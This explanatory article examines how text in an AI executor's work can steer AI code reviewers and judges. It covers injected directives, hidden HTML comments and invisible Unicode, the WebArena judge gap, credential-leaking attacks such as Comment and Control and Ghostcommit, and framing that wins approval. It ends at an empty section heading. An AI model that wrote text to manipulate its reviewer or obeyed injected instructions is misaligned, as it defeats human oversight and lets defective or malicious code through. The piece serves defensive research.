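# When the work under review contains text that steers the AI reviewer

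## Executors, reviewers and the text that passes between them

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a web browser. Agents now write a large share of new software, as well as reports and many other kinds of answers. People cannot read all of it, so they often have a second AI model check the first one's output. The agent that does the task is the executor. The model that approves, rejects or scores the result is the reviewer, and a reviewer whose score is used as a training reward or a benchmark result is a judge.

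The reviewer bases its verdict on what it reads, much of which the executor wrote. A sentence in the work can therefore turn a rejection into an approval without changing the work's quality. Security specialists call this prompt injection when an attacker does it, but it can also happen without an attacker.

### A pull request with no human reviewer

The clearest cases come from software development. A developer or an agent proposes a code change by opening a pull request, which bundles the change with a title, a description and a comment thread. The change can merge into the shared code once a reviewer approves it. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, an April 2026 post by the web-hosting company Vercel, describes a setup in which that reviewer is usually a model.

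The repository receives over 400 pull requests a week. For each one, a Gemini model gets the title, the description and the diff (the lines that the change adds and removes). It returns quotations from the diff, a rationale, a list of changes and a label of HIGH or LOW risk. The designers put the label last because a language model produces its answer in order, and they wanted it to pick out evidence before choosing a label. A LOW label triggers an automatic approval, which satisfies the rule that used to require human approval, while a HIGH label sends the change to a person. Two fixed rules outside the model always send changes to 100 or more files, and changes to certain protected paths, to a human.

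Suppose the executor's change weakens a login check, but its title calls it a styling fix. If the model relies on the title, it labels the change LOW and no person looks at it. Vercel's engineers treat the classifier as open to attack, and they describe the worst case as one low-risk pull request getting approved. That seems too mild, because an attack would change the risk label itself. The worst case is a high-risk change labeled low-risk, which only the rules outside the model could then block.

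### What the executor can write

A model's context is all the text it receives before it answers: its instructions and the material it is to examine. In a code review the executor may be the source of

- the diff, including comments inside the code, which have no effect when the program runs;
- the title and description;
- the commit messages, short notes that accompany each saved step of the change;
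- test reports and logs;
- replies to the reviewer's earlier remarks;
- its own transcript, the record of its reasoning and tool use, where the reviewer gets one.

Reviewers differ in how much of this they receive. Vercel's classifier gets three items. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes a larger system, in which up to seven specialised reviewers examine security, performance and so on. A coordinating agent then weighs their findings and approves or blocks the change. The author's description of the change goes into the coordinator's prompt. Some descriptions contained so many logs that they exceeded the operating system's limit on command-line arguments, and the engineers had to pass them in another way.

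The code-hosting site GitHub offers an AI reviewer called Copilot. According to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, Copilot also reads linked issues and other pull requests, and it can reuse what it noticed in one review during later ones. An executor with permission to open an issue could thus put text in front of the reviewer without touching the pull request. Replies to review comments can also reach an AI reviewer. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who has AI check whether the fixes claimed in such replies are real.

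These texts do not deserve equal trust. What code does is unaffected by what anyone writes about it, whereas a description is only a claim. Test reports fall between the two. A log from the company's own build system records a run that took place, though the tests can print whatever their author chose. A log that the executor pasted into the description deserves no more trust than the rest of the description.

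### One sequence of tokens

If a human reviewer found "approve this" written in the code, they would recognise it as part of the material under review. A language model has no built-in way to do this, because the surrounding software joins the instructions and the material into one sequence of tokens (chunks of text about the size of a short word) before passing it to the model.

The formal definition of a judge hides this a little. Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the verdict as

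R = P_θ(X, C)

where X is the work under evaluation, C holds the instructions, criteria and any worked examples, θ stands for the model's trained weights and R is the resulting score, ranking or choice. On paper X and C are separate arguments, like two boxes on a form. In the scoring step that Al Masoud and colleagues go on to describe, the model runs over the two concatenated. Chat systems do insert special markers between the developer's instructions and other text, but the markers are tokens as well. The model has learned to treat what follows one marker differently from what follows another, and nothing compels it to.

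In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares the two attacks. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Programmers solved that problem with parameterised queries, which keep the typed value in a slot that the database engine can never interpret as a command. A language model has no such slot and only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions over anything in the data, or mark the data off for it, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish between the two. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* likewise explains that instructions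 and input are both strings of ordinary language, so the model has to rely on past training and the prompts themselves to tell them apart.

The argument is about guarantees, and it allows for large differences in how often reviewers obey the orders they find in a diff. A model can learn to disregard most of these orders, so how often it obeys them has to be measured.

David C prefers to compare the problem to a "confused deputy", a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges tricks into acting for them. A reviewer that can approve work fits this description closely. The usual remedy is to restrict what the deputy can do. Vercel applies it strictly by giving its classifier no tools and allowing it to return only two labels. This prevents a manipulated classifier from deleting files or leaking secrets, but it protects the verdict much less, because the classifier can still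 return the label that favors the executor.

### Directives, hidden text and framing

A prompt injection is text that sits in the material a model is meant to examine and changes the model's behavior as an instruction would. A directive is an injection that orders the reviewer to do something, such as give a passing grade. Hidden text is text that the model receives but a person looking at the same work does not see. A directive can also be hidden, as in David C's example of a job applicant's CV with an invisible line telling the screening model to approve the candidate for interview.

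Hidden text matters most where a person is supposed to vouch for what the model reads. PyTorch's *mergedog* (2026) documents a tool that uses a language model to see approved pull requests through to merging into the machine-learning library. When a maintainer approves a pull request, the tool adds the exact state of the code and all *visible* text on the page to its trusted set. It assumes that a person has looked at what it trusts, but nobody has looked at text that the page does not display. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes characters with no visible shape, and Vercel reports that GitHub preserves them in diffs. Vercel strips several families of these characters from everything its classifier reads, and cites a campaign that used such characters for prompt injection across more than 150 repositories.

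Framing is a description of the work that pushes the reviewer towards approval without giving it an order. It may present a risky change as routine, or report tests that nobody ran. Calling this "injection" stretches the word, and framing is harder to rule out by definition than a directive, because reviewers need descriptions to understand the work and every honest description is also an argument for the change. The useful test is whether the work meets the standard. If a change that fails the standard is approved because of its description, the description has caused an error, even if every sentence in it is true. The size of such effects is again an empirical question.

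Vercel requires the model to quote the diff before it picks a label, which is partly a guard against framing because it bases the decision on the code rather than the title. But comments are part of the diff, so the executor can write text that the model then quotes as evidence. Vercel tests for manipulation through code comments each time it deploys the classifier, but this is one of only three attack scenarios, which cover little of what a diff can contain.

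### Where the text comes from

The obvious source of text that steers the reviewer is an outside attacker. The attacker may submit the pull request directly, or may leave the text on a web page or in a bug report that somebody else's agent later reads and copies into its work. That agent, the executor, then passes the attacker's text to the reviewer, and the person running it is a victim of the attack.

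Steering text can also come from an executor that reasons about its reviewer. An agent may learn from its instructions, or infer from earlier rejections, that a model will check its work, and then write for that model. The agent need not be hostile to do this, because an agent whose goal is to get a change merged has a reason to write whatever will achieve that.

The remaining origin involves no intent. Optimization pressure is any process that keeps or reinforces outputs because they scored well, including training, search and repeated resubmission. If a phrase raises approval rates, such a process will favour it whether or not any model or person has noticed the connection. Meta's review system illustrates how selection can enter ordinary operations. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, describe "runbooks", stored prompts that each direct an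 agent to make one kind of code change. A runbook qualifies for automatic merging on its record over the past 60 days, and one with an established safety record can rise to as many as 2,000 merged changes a day. If two runbooks produced equally good code, but one tended to describe its changes in words that made the AI reviewer more likely to approve them, that runbook would build up its record faster. The pressure in Meta's case is probably weak, because the record also has to show no production incidents and few reverts (changes that engineers later undo), and wording cannot alter those. A process that selected on the reviewer's verdict alone would lack these checks.

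The origin of the text matters because some common precautions address only one origin. PyTorch (2026) announced in May that it would build an open-source version of Meta's system, with automatic approvals only for maintainers who already have approval rights over the files, reasoning that the method depends on trust in the author. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the result is now in use. Vercel likewise never gives automatic approval to first-time contributors. These rules prevent strangers from getting automatic approval, but they do little about a trusted maintainer's own agent, which may have picked up someone else's text, learned what its reviewer tends to approve, or come out of training with habits that win approval.

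### Measuring the effect

A false approval is the approval of work that fails the standard the reviewer is supposed to apply. The false approval rate is the share of failing items that the reviewer approves. The injection effect is the rise in that rate caused by the added text, with the work itself held fixed:

injection effect = false approval rate with the added text − false approval rate without it

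Suppose a reviewer approves 5 of 100 bad code changes. The experimenter then adds a passage to each description without altering the code, and the reviewer approves 30. The injection effect is the difference, 25 percentage points. Many security papers would report "attack success 30%", which is accurate but omits the baseline. A careless reviewer that approved 28 of the 100 without the passage and 30 with it would have the same attack success rate, although the passage had almost no effect. The two reviewers also need different fixes. The careless one needs to get better at finding defects, while the first already finds them well enough without the passage and needs to get better at resisting such text.

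With 100 changes in each condition, chance could move the 25-point estimate by about ten points either way, so small differences between reviewers in small experiments are weak evidence. A careful experiment also includes a condition with neutral text of similar length, because any added text may shift a verdict slightly. The 25 points are a share of bad changes only, so a team that receives 40 bad changes a month, all containing the passage, would merge about ten more of them than before.

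Everyday operating figures don't measure how injected text affects an AI reviewer. Vercel reports that engineers reverted none of 671 low-risk changes that skipped human review, compared with 2 of 513 that a human reviewed. Adams and colleagues report that changes going through Meta's automated system have a third of the revert rate of other changes and a fiftieth of the production incident rate. Both results are encouraging about ordinary traffic, but the systems select low-risk changes, which accounts for some unknown part of Meta's advantage, and nobody reverts a bad change that goes unnoticed. Neither comparison varies the text accompanying the changes. Measuring an injection effect also requires work with known defects, which an experimenter usually has to plant.

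### How often AI reviews AI

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) give the broadest count of AI reviews of agent-written code, in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*. They searched public GitHub activity from January 2024 to mid-April 2026 for the signatures that coding agents leave, such as a standard line at the end of a description, and identified 2,830,284 pull requests by agents. At least one AI product reviewed 248,641 of these (8.8%). The same product wrote and reviewed the change in 208,145 cases, mostly Copilot reviewing Copilot, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269. Both counts include the 4,773 pull requests that had both kinds of review. The number of agent pull requests reviewed by AI rose from fewer than a hundred in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

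The counts are lower bounds because they exclude agents that leave no signature. The data also do not show whether a human reviewed the same change. "Same product" does not mean "same model", since one product may run several models.

The share is higher in better-known projects. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in repositories with at least 100 stars. About 61% had no recorded review. Among those with a review, AI alone did the reviewing in 58.8% of cases, humans alone in 10.1%, and both in the rest. AI therefore reviewed about 35% of all the agents' pull requests, four times the share in the broader count. The different choice of repositories probably explains much of the gap. In repositories with both human and agent authors, 52.9% of the reviewed human pull requests had only AI reviewers,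 close to the 57.6% for agents.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses company records to track 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software firm whose management had called for doubled output. As the AI-written share rose from near zero to about 90%, the number of pull requests per human reviewer roughly doubled. Within months of management's call, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without a comment. The firm was unusually keen on AI, so its figures are towards the high end. In Newman and colleagues' survey of 2,590 developers at a large multinational, 93% had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they were reviewing, and 82% had used AI for review themselves.

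Most AI reviews are still comments, which carry less weight than approvals. Copilot accounted for more than one in five code reviews on GitHub by March 2026, and since August it can automatically review pull requests by bots, including GitHub's own coding agent, if the organization turns on the necessary policy. According to GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026), a notice of 1 September, every review now includes an assessment of whether the change is ready to approve, but that assessment does not count towards a merge. Actual approvals are off by default, but once an administrator enables them, they count towards the number that the repository requires. New commits cancel a Copilot approval, so an author cannot get a clean change approved and then substitute another. The author can still request a new review, however, and an agent could do so repeatedly, revising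 the change each time.

Several companies have gone further than GitHub's default. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that over 19% of pull requests across the firm's two main codebases merge on automatic approval, with no human reviewer, and that agents drive over 93% of all pull requests there. By the time Adams and colleagues wrote, Meta's system had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000 of them, including some agent-written changes that no human had reviewed. More products are arriving, and Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Ship Takes Aim at the Code Review Bottleneck* that in November Anthropic launched a set of agents that review pull requests.

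An AI reviewer that can only comment can still influence the outcome. When Newman and colleagues asked developers about AI-generated comments, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid or relevant, and 57% said they use them to understand the change or decide where to look. An injection that stopped the AI reviewer from commenting on one file would give those developers less reason to open it.

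## Instructions addressed to the reviewer, visible and hidden

An instruction to the reviewer specifies a particular verdict, so experimenters can easily check whether the reviewer obeyed. Small and older models often obey. The strongest models that researchers tested in 2026 ignored most simple instructions, but more elaborate attacks still worked on some of them.

### How an answer becomes part of the rubric

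WebArena is a benchmark of 812 tasks that an agent carries out on websites. Many tasks have a short correct answer that a program can look for. Others allow different wordings, and for these the benchmark asks an AI judge. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, audited WebArena and nine other agent benchmarks in May. Their tool, BenchJack, sends a coding agent through a benchmark's source code to look for ways to score without doing the tasks. In WebArena, an agent's answer turns into a score as follows:

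1. The benchmark contains a template for the judge's prompt, with a rubric and a gap for the agent's answer.
2. The agent ends its task by submitting an answer, which can be any text.
3. The software copies that text into the gap exactly as the agent wrote it. It adds no marks to show where the answer starts and ends.
4. The judge receives the rubric and the answer as one continuous text.
5. The judge returns a verdict, which can decide the whole task.

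Suppose an agent has to find the total of a customer's last order but never does. It could instead submit a statement that it has met the request and that the rubric requires a passing verdict. After step 3, that statement sits next to the real rubric and is written in the same kind of English. The judge can tell only from the meaning of the words which part the agent wrote and which part the benchmark's designers wrote.

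Wang and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the judge treats anything the agent writes as an instruction. A judge can recognise a sentence that does not belong in the rubric and ignore it.

BenchJack found 219 flaws in the ten benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues rank judge injection among the milder of their eight classes of flaw. It was not the main flaw behind any of the ten exploits, and their near-perfect score on WebArena relied mainly on leaked answers and loose text matching. An agent that set out to cheat on these benchmarks would have had easier ways to do it than judge injection. It would have fewer easy alternatives when a code reviewer's approval is the last check before a change enters the shared code.

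### Early measurements

*Exploring the Robustness of Model-Graded Evaluations and Automated Interpretability* (Lermen and Kvapil, 2023) reports some of the first tests of instructions addressed to an AI grader. The tests used GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, with very small samples.

One test had ten prompts about fruit, half asking for jokes and half for dull facts, and the grader rated how funny the answers were from 1 to 5. When the answers included an order to score them highly, GPT-3.5-turbo's average rating rose from 2.9 to 4.1. GPT-4's went from 2.1 to 2.0, and one of its responses stated that the order was not part of the joke. But GPT-4 rated all ten answers 5 when they instead included a claim that the joke had already been graded, followed by a small sum whose answer was 5. GPT-4 apparently took the sum as its new task and reported the result, which the scoring software read as a grade.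 A model can therefore resist an obvious order but still be steered by text that leads it to treat something else as its task.

In a second test, the graders rated 24 plans for deceptiveness, again from 1 to 5, and the injections were meant to lower the rating. A plain order lowered GPT-4's rating from 2.92 to 2.63 and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 3.08 to 2.67. With 24 plans, differences of that size could be chance. The version with a sum lowered GPT-4's rating to 1.33, which is much harder to attribute to chance. Lermen and Kvapil also point out that the task is an odd one for testing injections, because a grader could reasonably treat an injected order as further evidence of deception.

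Their most instructive test used 15 arithmetic puzzles, in which the tested model had to combine four numbers into an expression with a given value. The grader's prompt marked where the submission began and ended. Without an injection, GPT-3.5-turbo solved 8 of the 15 puzzles, and the grader seemed to judge the solutions correctly. The researchers then told the tested model to output a prepared text that contained an imitation of the closing mark, a made-up verdict, and a new, much easier puzzle with its answer. The grader accepted 14 of the 15 submissions.

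The injection effect was much larger than the 40-percentage-point gain in the reported scores, from 53.3% to 93.3%. None of the injected submissions solved the real puzzle, so all 14 acceptances were false approvals, compared with a baseline that was apparently close to zero. In the one remaining case, the tested model declined to produce the text, so the grader never saw it. The boundary marks did not help because the researchers knew what they looked like and could copy them. Marks that the executor cannot predict belong with the defences.

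In *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Maloyan and Namiot (2025) ran a larger experiment, testing five judges on four tasks: two about which answers people prefer, one general benchmark of model answers, and one code review task. They sampled 50 items per task and used the verdict on each item without an attack as the baseline. They counted an attack as successful if it moved the score by at least two points or, where the judge compared two answers, changed the verdict.

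| Judge | Success with a plain order | Verdict changed by a plain order | Success with machine-searched text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 66.7% | 29.1% | 73.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 57.5% | 41.2% | 72.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | 43.2% | 58.2% |
| GPT-4 | 32.4% | 18.5% | 45.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29.8% | 16.9% | 42.9% |

The highest figure, 73.8%, came from using a genetic algorithm against the judge Gemma-3-4B. The algorithm repeatedly varies a text and keeps the versions that move the judge most. On that judge, a one-sentence order reached 66.7%, and the average over all four kinds of attack was 65.9%. The genetic algorithm added more against the stronger judges, about 13 percentage points for both GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

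These rates probably overstate what an executor could achieve. Maloyan and Namiot tested attackers who write the material under review and attackers who can tamper with the judge's own instructions. An executor is normally the first kind. Measured separately, the plain order succeeds 42.3% of the time from inside the material and 58.7% from inside the instructions. The table's plain-order column averages about 49%, close to the midpoint of those two rates, which suggests that it mixes both kinds of attacker. The success criterion is also generous, because it counts any change of two points, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus ran at default settings, where a model can score the same item differently on different runs.

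The code review task was the hardest to manipulate. Plain orders succeeded there 38.9% of the time, compared with 63.4% for one of the preference tasks. Maloyan and Namiot suggest that this is because preference judgments are more subjective. That makes sense, because a judge has better grounds for resisting an order when it can point to a bug than when it has little more than an impression of style.

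Maloyan and Namiot also examined a competition on the data science site Kaggle, in which people wrote short essays designed to make AI judges disagree with one another. Nearly all the successful entries contained an explicit order to output a particular score. The winner put a long string of rare words before the order, apparently to confuse the judge. When Maloyan and Namiot tried a similar text, it did worse than the plain order on all five of their judges. The rare words may have suited the competition's judges, or the winner may have succeeded in spite of them, so a text's success is poor evidence of which parts made it effective.

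Some researchers have hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their academic papers, and Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *When Reject Turns into Accept*, measured how well this can work. They put 15 different texts, some instructions and others closer to persuasion, in tiny white type on the last page of each document. Eight open models reviewed 200 documents and five proprietary models reviewed 50, and each document's score, out of 35, was compared with its score without the hidden text. The hidden text changed the decision in up to 86.26% of cases for open models. Mistral-Small's scores rose by as much as 13.95 points, nearly three steps on a seven-step scale that starts at strong reject. Model size did not explain the differences. Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters gained up to 13.5 points, while Qwen3 with 30 billion gained at most 2.3. GPT-5's scores barely changed, but those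 of its smaller version, GPT-5-mini, rose by 1.8 points with one of the texts. Thirty of the 200 documents were conference templates containing no research, so accepting any of them would clearly be a false approval.

### Graders in 2026

*This is an Excellent Paper* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania, reports the most careful measurement of how plain orders affect AI reviewers. Models graded 72 student papers and 72 longer research papers on five criteria, for a total between 0 and 10. Each paper had a control version and six versions with an injection, which was either a single sentence or a long paragraph, placed at the beginning, middle or end. Every model graded each version ten times, for roughly 40,000 gradings in all.

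GPT-4o mini, the oldest and smallest model tested, scored papers nearly 20 percentage points higher on average when they contained instructions to the reviewer, or about two points on the ten-point scale. The average rise for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro together was 2.6 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro accounted for most of that rise, and its scores went up by more than 10 percentage points when the long injected paragraph was at the beginning or in the middle of a paper. The same paragraph had no effect on Gemini 3 Pro when it was at the end, although the end was the most effective position for GPT-4o mini. Long injections raised scores more than short ones did, up to six times as much with GPT-4o mini.

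An average rise of 2.6 percentage points, which Wanjura and colleagues call negligible for grading essays, can come from different patterns of scores, and the pattern matters. Suppose that papers normally get 5 out of 10, and that a grader either ignores the instruction or follows it completely and awards full marks. Following it in about one grading out of twenty would raise the average by 2.6 percentage points. A small increase in every paper's score could produce the same average. The small increase would change few pass or fail decisions, but a reviewer that follows the instruction completely one time in twenty would let through one in twenty of the bad changes that contain it. A reviewer's owner would need to see the spread of the scores as well as their mean.

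Tests with models from the second half of 2026 gave broadly similar results, but mostly on tasks other than grading. *Semantic Overlays* (August 2026) reports that a model complied with the injected text in 6.3% of 14,441 documents when nothing marked that text as untrusted. The documents covered ten kinds of demand, such as disclosing data or running a command, and ten ways of making the demand seem legitimate.

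*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (November 2026) tested injections in material that a model uses to draft compliance documents. The average success rate was 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 55.8% for GPT-4o, and between 83.8% and 89.7% for three small open models from Qwen, Meta and Mistral. The experimenters did not check whether the documents were correct without an injection, so there is no baseline of ordinary errors to subtract from these rates.

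Success rates depended heavily on the kind of attack. Attempts to override Claude Sonnet 5's instructions never succeeded, and attempts to break the output format, extract information or suppress content succeeded in 5% of trials or fewer. Most of its 10.7% must therefore have come from other kinds of attack. GPT-4o also resisted override attempts better than most other models, but attacks meant to falsify the document's content worked on it every time. A reviewer could likewise disregard an order to approve and still copy a false statement about the work into its assessment.

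Low attack success rates on fixed texts also do not mean that a determined attacker will fail. The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a proof of concept in which researchers spread injected text through the source code of a software library and then asked coding agents to review the library's security. The text got Anthropic's Claude Code (running Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5) to run the attacker's code. Some of these models were among the most resistant in other tests. The exploit targeted the reviewer's machine rather than its verdict, but an attacker who controls the machine could presumably change the report as well.

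### Reviewers that do not mention the order

In the Wharton experiment, the three frontier models mentioned the attempt to manipulate their grading in only 1.4% of gradings. The long paragraph included a request not to mention it, which could explain some of the omissions. But the single sentence included no such request, and the models still reported it only 2.3% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the most resistant models, commented on an injection in just 0.1% of gradings. The rubric covered things like structure and the use of evidence, so a model could complete it without mentioning a stray sentence.

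A reviewer can also obey an injected instruction without mentioning it. *Semantic Overlays* gives the example of an injection that demands the single word "Approved" as the whole response. If the model complies, anyone who reads only its output sees an ordinary approval.

This makes obedience hard to count. *Semantic Overlays* used one AI step to identify the behavior the injection called for and another to check the response for signs of it. The second step had to quote its evidence, and a program checked the quotation against the response. A cheaper AI grader tried earlier was right in only 68.3% of the cases it flagged as obedience, which inflated the count by almost half. Obedience rates can therefore differ between studies because of the counting method as well as the models.

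A reviewer's silence about an attack also doesn't show that the model failed to detect it. *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (2026) examines five open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, mainly the smallest of three from the Qwen family. Each model acted as a customer service agent and received 300 queries, some of which contained attacks. In the small Qwen model, a simple classifier could tell whether an attack was present from the internal activity in the early layers, the first steps in the model's processing. But changing that activity had almost no effect on whether the model complied until layer 19. Detecting the attack and deciding to obey it appear to be separate steps, at least in this model. If larger reviewers work the same way, some may carry information about an injection without mentioning it in the review, but nobody has shown this for a reviewer giving verdicts.

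### Two views of the same work

An HTML comment can hide text on GitHub. People write descriptions and issues there in Markdown, a simple formatting language that allows comments that stay in the source but do not appear on the finished page. An AI reviewer normally receives the source, so it can read comments that a person, who normally reads the page, would not see. The invisible Unicode characters that Vercel strips from its classifier's input can also hide text from a person but not from an AI reviewer.

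White text on a white background is invisible to a person reading a PDF, but software that converts the file for a language model extracts the words and usually drops their colour. Sahoo and colleagues reproduced this with a common conversion tool, and the models received the hidden text along with the rest of the paper.

Hiding an instruction mainly keeps people from noticing it and does little to make the model follow it. Once an HTML comment or white text is converted to tokens, the model processes it much like any other part of the work, so how often models follow visible instructions should be a fair guide to how often they follow hidden ones. Hiding helps an attacker when a maintainer looks at the change before or after the AI reviewer does. Where changes merge on an AI approval alone, as many do at Vercel and Intercom, hiding gives no advantage until somebody investigates.

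Images are a partial exception, because a model may respond differently to words in a picture than to the same words in text. According to IT-Online's *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails* (2026), researchers at the security company DeepKeep put near-invisible instructions into images in public code repositories, then asked models including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 to build a feature based on those repositories. In one test, a model asked for a simple information page also added a login system with an administrator account that the attacker could use. DeepKeep says that the models it manipulated would have refused the same attack in plain text. It also found that slanting the words hid them from scanners that search images for text, while the models could still read them. DeepKeep has a commercial interest in the problem. Its test also involved models writing code,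 so it shows what an executor might pick up from an image but not whether a reviewer would change its verdict.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan disclosed Comment and Control, an attack he had developed with help from two Johns Hopkins researchers. It worked on three AI agents that run inside GitHub Actions, a service that starts automated jobs when something happens in a repository. The project's passwords and access keys were available in the same environment. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's account.

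One of the three agents, Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, was a reviewer. It examines pull requests for vulnerabilities, and it pasted the pull request's title straight into its prompt. Wang and colleagues found the same flaw in WebArena, where the pasted text was an answer instead of a title. Guan opened a pull request and wrote instructions in its title, in full view, for the model to run commands that list running programs and their settings. The model ran them and returned the output, including access keys, as a "security finding", which the tool then posted on the pull request. GitHub starts the job automatically when somebody opens a pull request, so in a project that gave the job its keys, the attack could take effect before anyone read the title.

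The other two agents were working on issues. Google's Gemini CLI Action published its own access key in a reply after Guan posted a series of comments. GitHub's Copilot agent, which writes code to resolve issues, was the only one of the three that Guan attacked with hidden text. He put the instructions in an HTML comment inside a harmless-looking request, so a maintainer who assigned the issue to Copilot would have seen only the harmless part. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* explains that the attack got past all three layers of protection GitHub had added around the agent.

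Comment and Control stole credentials rather than changing a verdict on bad code. The attack on Anthropic's tool comes closest to changing a verdict, because text from a pull request determined what the reviewer reported as a finding. An attacker could try the same method to make the tool report no findings, but Guan's demonstrations do not measure how often that would work. The model might follow an instruction to suppress findings more or less readily than one that dictates a finding.

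The three companies confirmed the problem, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. Anthropic rated it critical and blocked the command that Guan used to read the keys, although Guan notes that another command does the same job. Anthropic also said that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That is a serious limitation in a security reviewer, because the people whose code it is supposed to catch have the strongest reason to manipulate it. GitHub called its case a known design limitation.

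### Ghostcommit

The ASSET Research Group, an academic team, built Ghostcommit as a proof of concept. The attack hides malicious instructions in an image that one AI model opens and another skips. Malwarebytes described it in July 2026 in *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images*.

An attacker opens a pull request that adds a picture and a file called AGENTS.md, where projects keep standing instructions for coding agents. In the file, the attacker tells agents to take a setting from the picture, which contains the real instructions. A human reviewer sees an ordinary configuration file and has little reason to study the picture. After the change is merged, a developer asks a coding agent to do an unrelated task. The agent reads AGENTS.md, opens the picture and follows the instructions in it. It reads the project's secret keys and writes them into the code in disguised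 form, where the attacker can collect them.

The researchers split the instructions this way because AI reviewers had caught the simpler version. Cyber Security News' *New Ghostcommit Attack Hides Malicious Prompts in Images to Exploit AI Agents* reports that two commercial reviewers, Cursor's Bugbot and CodeRabbit, immediately flagged a pull request that contained the same exploit in plain text and rated it high severity.

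Ghostcommit therefore depends on a favourable verdict, which it gets because the reviewer does not examine the part that would have made it object. The instructions are meant for the coding agent that comes later and obeys them, so teaching reviewers to ignore instructions would not help. The reviewer would have to open every file that a later agent might open, or reject files that it cannot read.

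Malwarebytes reports that in the same experiments, the software around the model made more difference than the choice of model. Under the coding tools Cursor and Antigravity, Anthropic's Sonnet model opened the picture and copied the secrets into the code. Under Claude Code, Sonnet read the instructions and refused, as did every other model the researchers tried with that tool. A figure such as the Wharton result for Claude Opus 4.5 applies to a model with a particular grading prompt, so a commercial reviewer built on the same model may do better or worse.

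### What happens when the executor is an agent

People wrote all these directives or set up search programs to produce them. In the arithmetic test, GPT-3.5-turbo output the injected text, but it was copying what the researchers had told it to write. Lermen and Kvapil worried that future systems would add such text unprompted, but their experiment could not show whether any would.

The number of extra false approvals depends on two quantities:

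extra false approvals = number of failing items that contain the text × injection effect

The experiments estimate the injection effect, or something close to it, for the texts the researchers chose. They don't measure how often an executor produces such a text without being told to, and no laboratory test of reviewers could. If a team's agents submitted 1,000 bad changes in a year and 10 of them contained a directive with an injection effect of 20 percentage points, the team would approve about two more bad changes than it otherwise would. If 500 contained one, it would approve about 100 more.

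The material reviewed in these studies also differs from what agents produce, since it was mostly jokes, essays, research papers and single answers. An agent's pull request can include thousands of lines of code, several logs and a long discussion, with a directive anywhere among them. The Wharton results suggest that length and placement could matter in ways that are hard to predict, since Gemini 3 Pro was more vulnerable with longer papers and the most effective position for an injection varied by model. The code review task in Maloyan and Namiot's study is closer to agents' work, but it used solutions to programming problems, and its judge models are now several generations old.

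Two more recent projects did test reviewers on code. In *Cloudflare finds AI code review can be fooled*, Cloudflare's researchers tested whether comments in 100 malicious or abusive scripts could steer AI reviewers away from a malicious verdict. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) uses Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 as reviewers, but its main attack rewrites the vulnerable code until the reviewer approves it, so its success rates do not measure how often reviewers follow instructions addressed to them.

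A more useful experiment would give a commercial reviewer defective changes written by coding agents, once with a directive and once with neutral text of the same length, and count how often the reviewer approved each version.

Even that experiment would cover only text that looks like an order. People who write directives usually state their demands openly, so a model has something to recognise, and developers can train models on thousands of similar examples. When an agent arrives at text because it tends to win approval, that text need not contain a demand. It might just describe flawed code as safe. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) tests this kind of claim on commercial code reviewers.

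## Persuasive framing that contains no instruction

A reviewer can safely ignore an order to approve, because no honest pull request needs one, but ignoring the author's description makes a change harder to judge. If a diff deletes a permission check, for example, the author may have removed a safeguard or moved it into a function that every request already passes through. The description is the quickest way to find out which. A reviewer that treated every description as hostile would either reject a lot of good work or have to infer each change's purpose from the code alone. Gong, Pinna and colleagues argue in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) that reviewers have to rely on descriptions when an agent wrote the code, because they can see so little of how the agent arrived at the change.

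Honest and dishonest authors can also use the same words. Either might write that the calling function already validates an input, and the reviewer has to read the code to find out whether that is true.

*When AI Agrees Too Much* distinguishes prompt injection, which takes over the model's instructions, from framing, which skews the model's judgment while it follows those instructions. Training a reviewer to obey only its owner therefore does little about framing, because a reviewer swayed by framing is still obeying its owner.

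### Telling a model that the work is good

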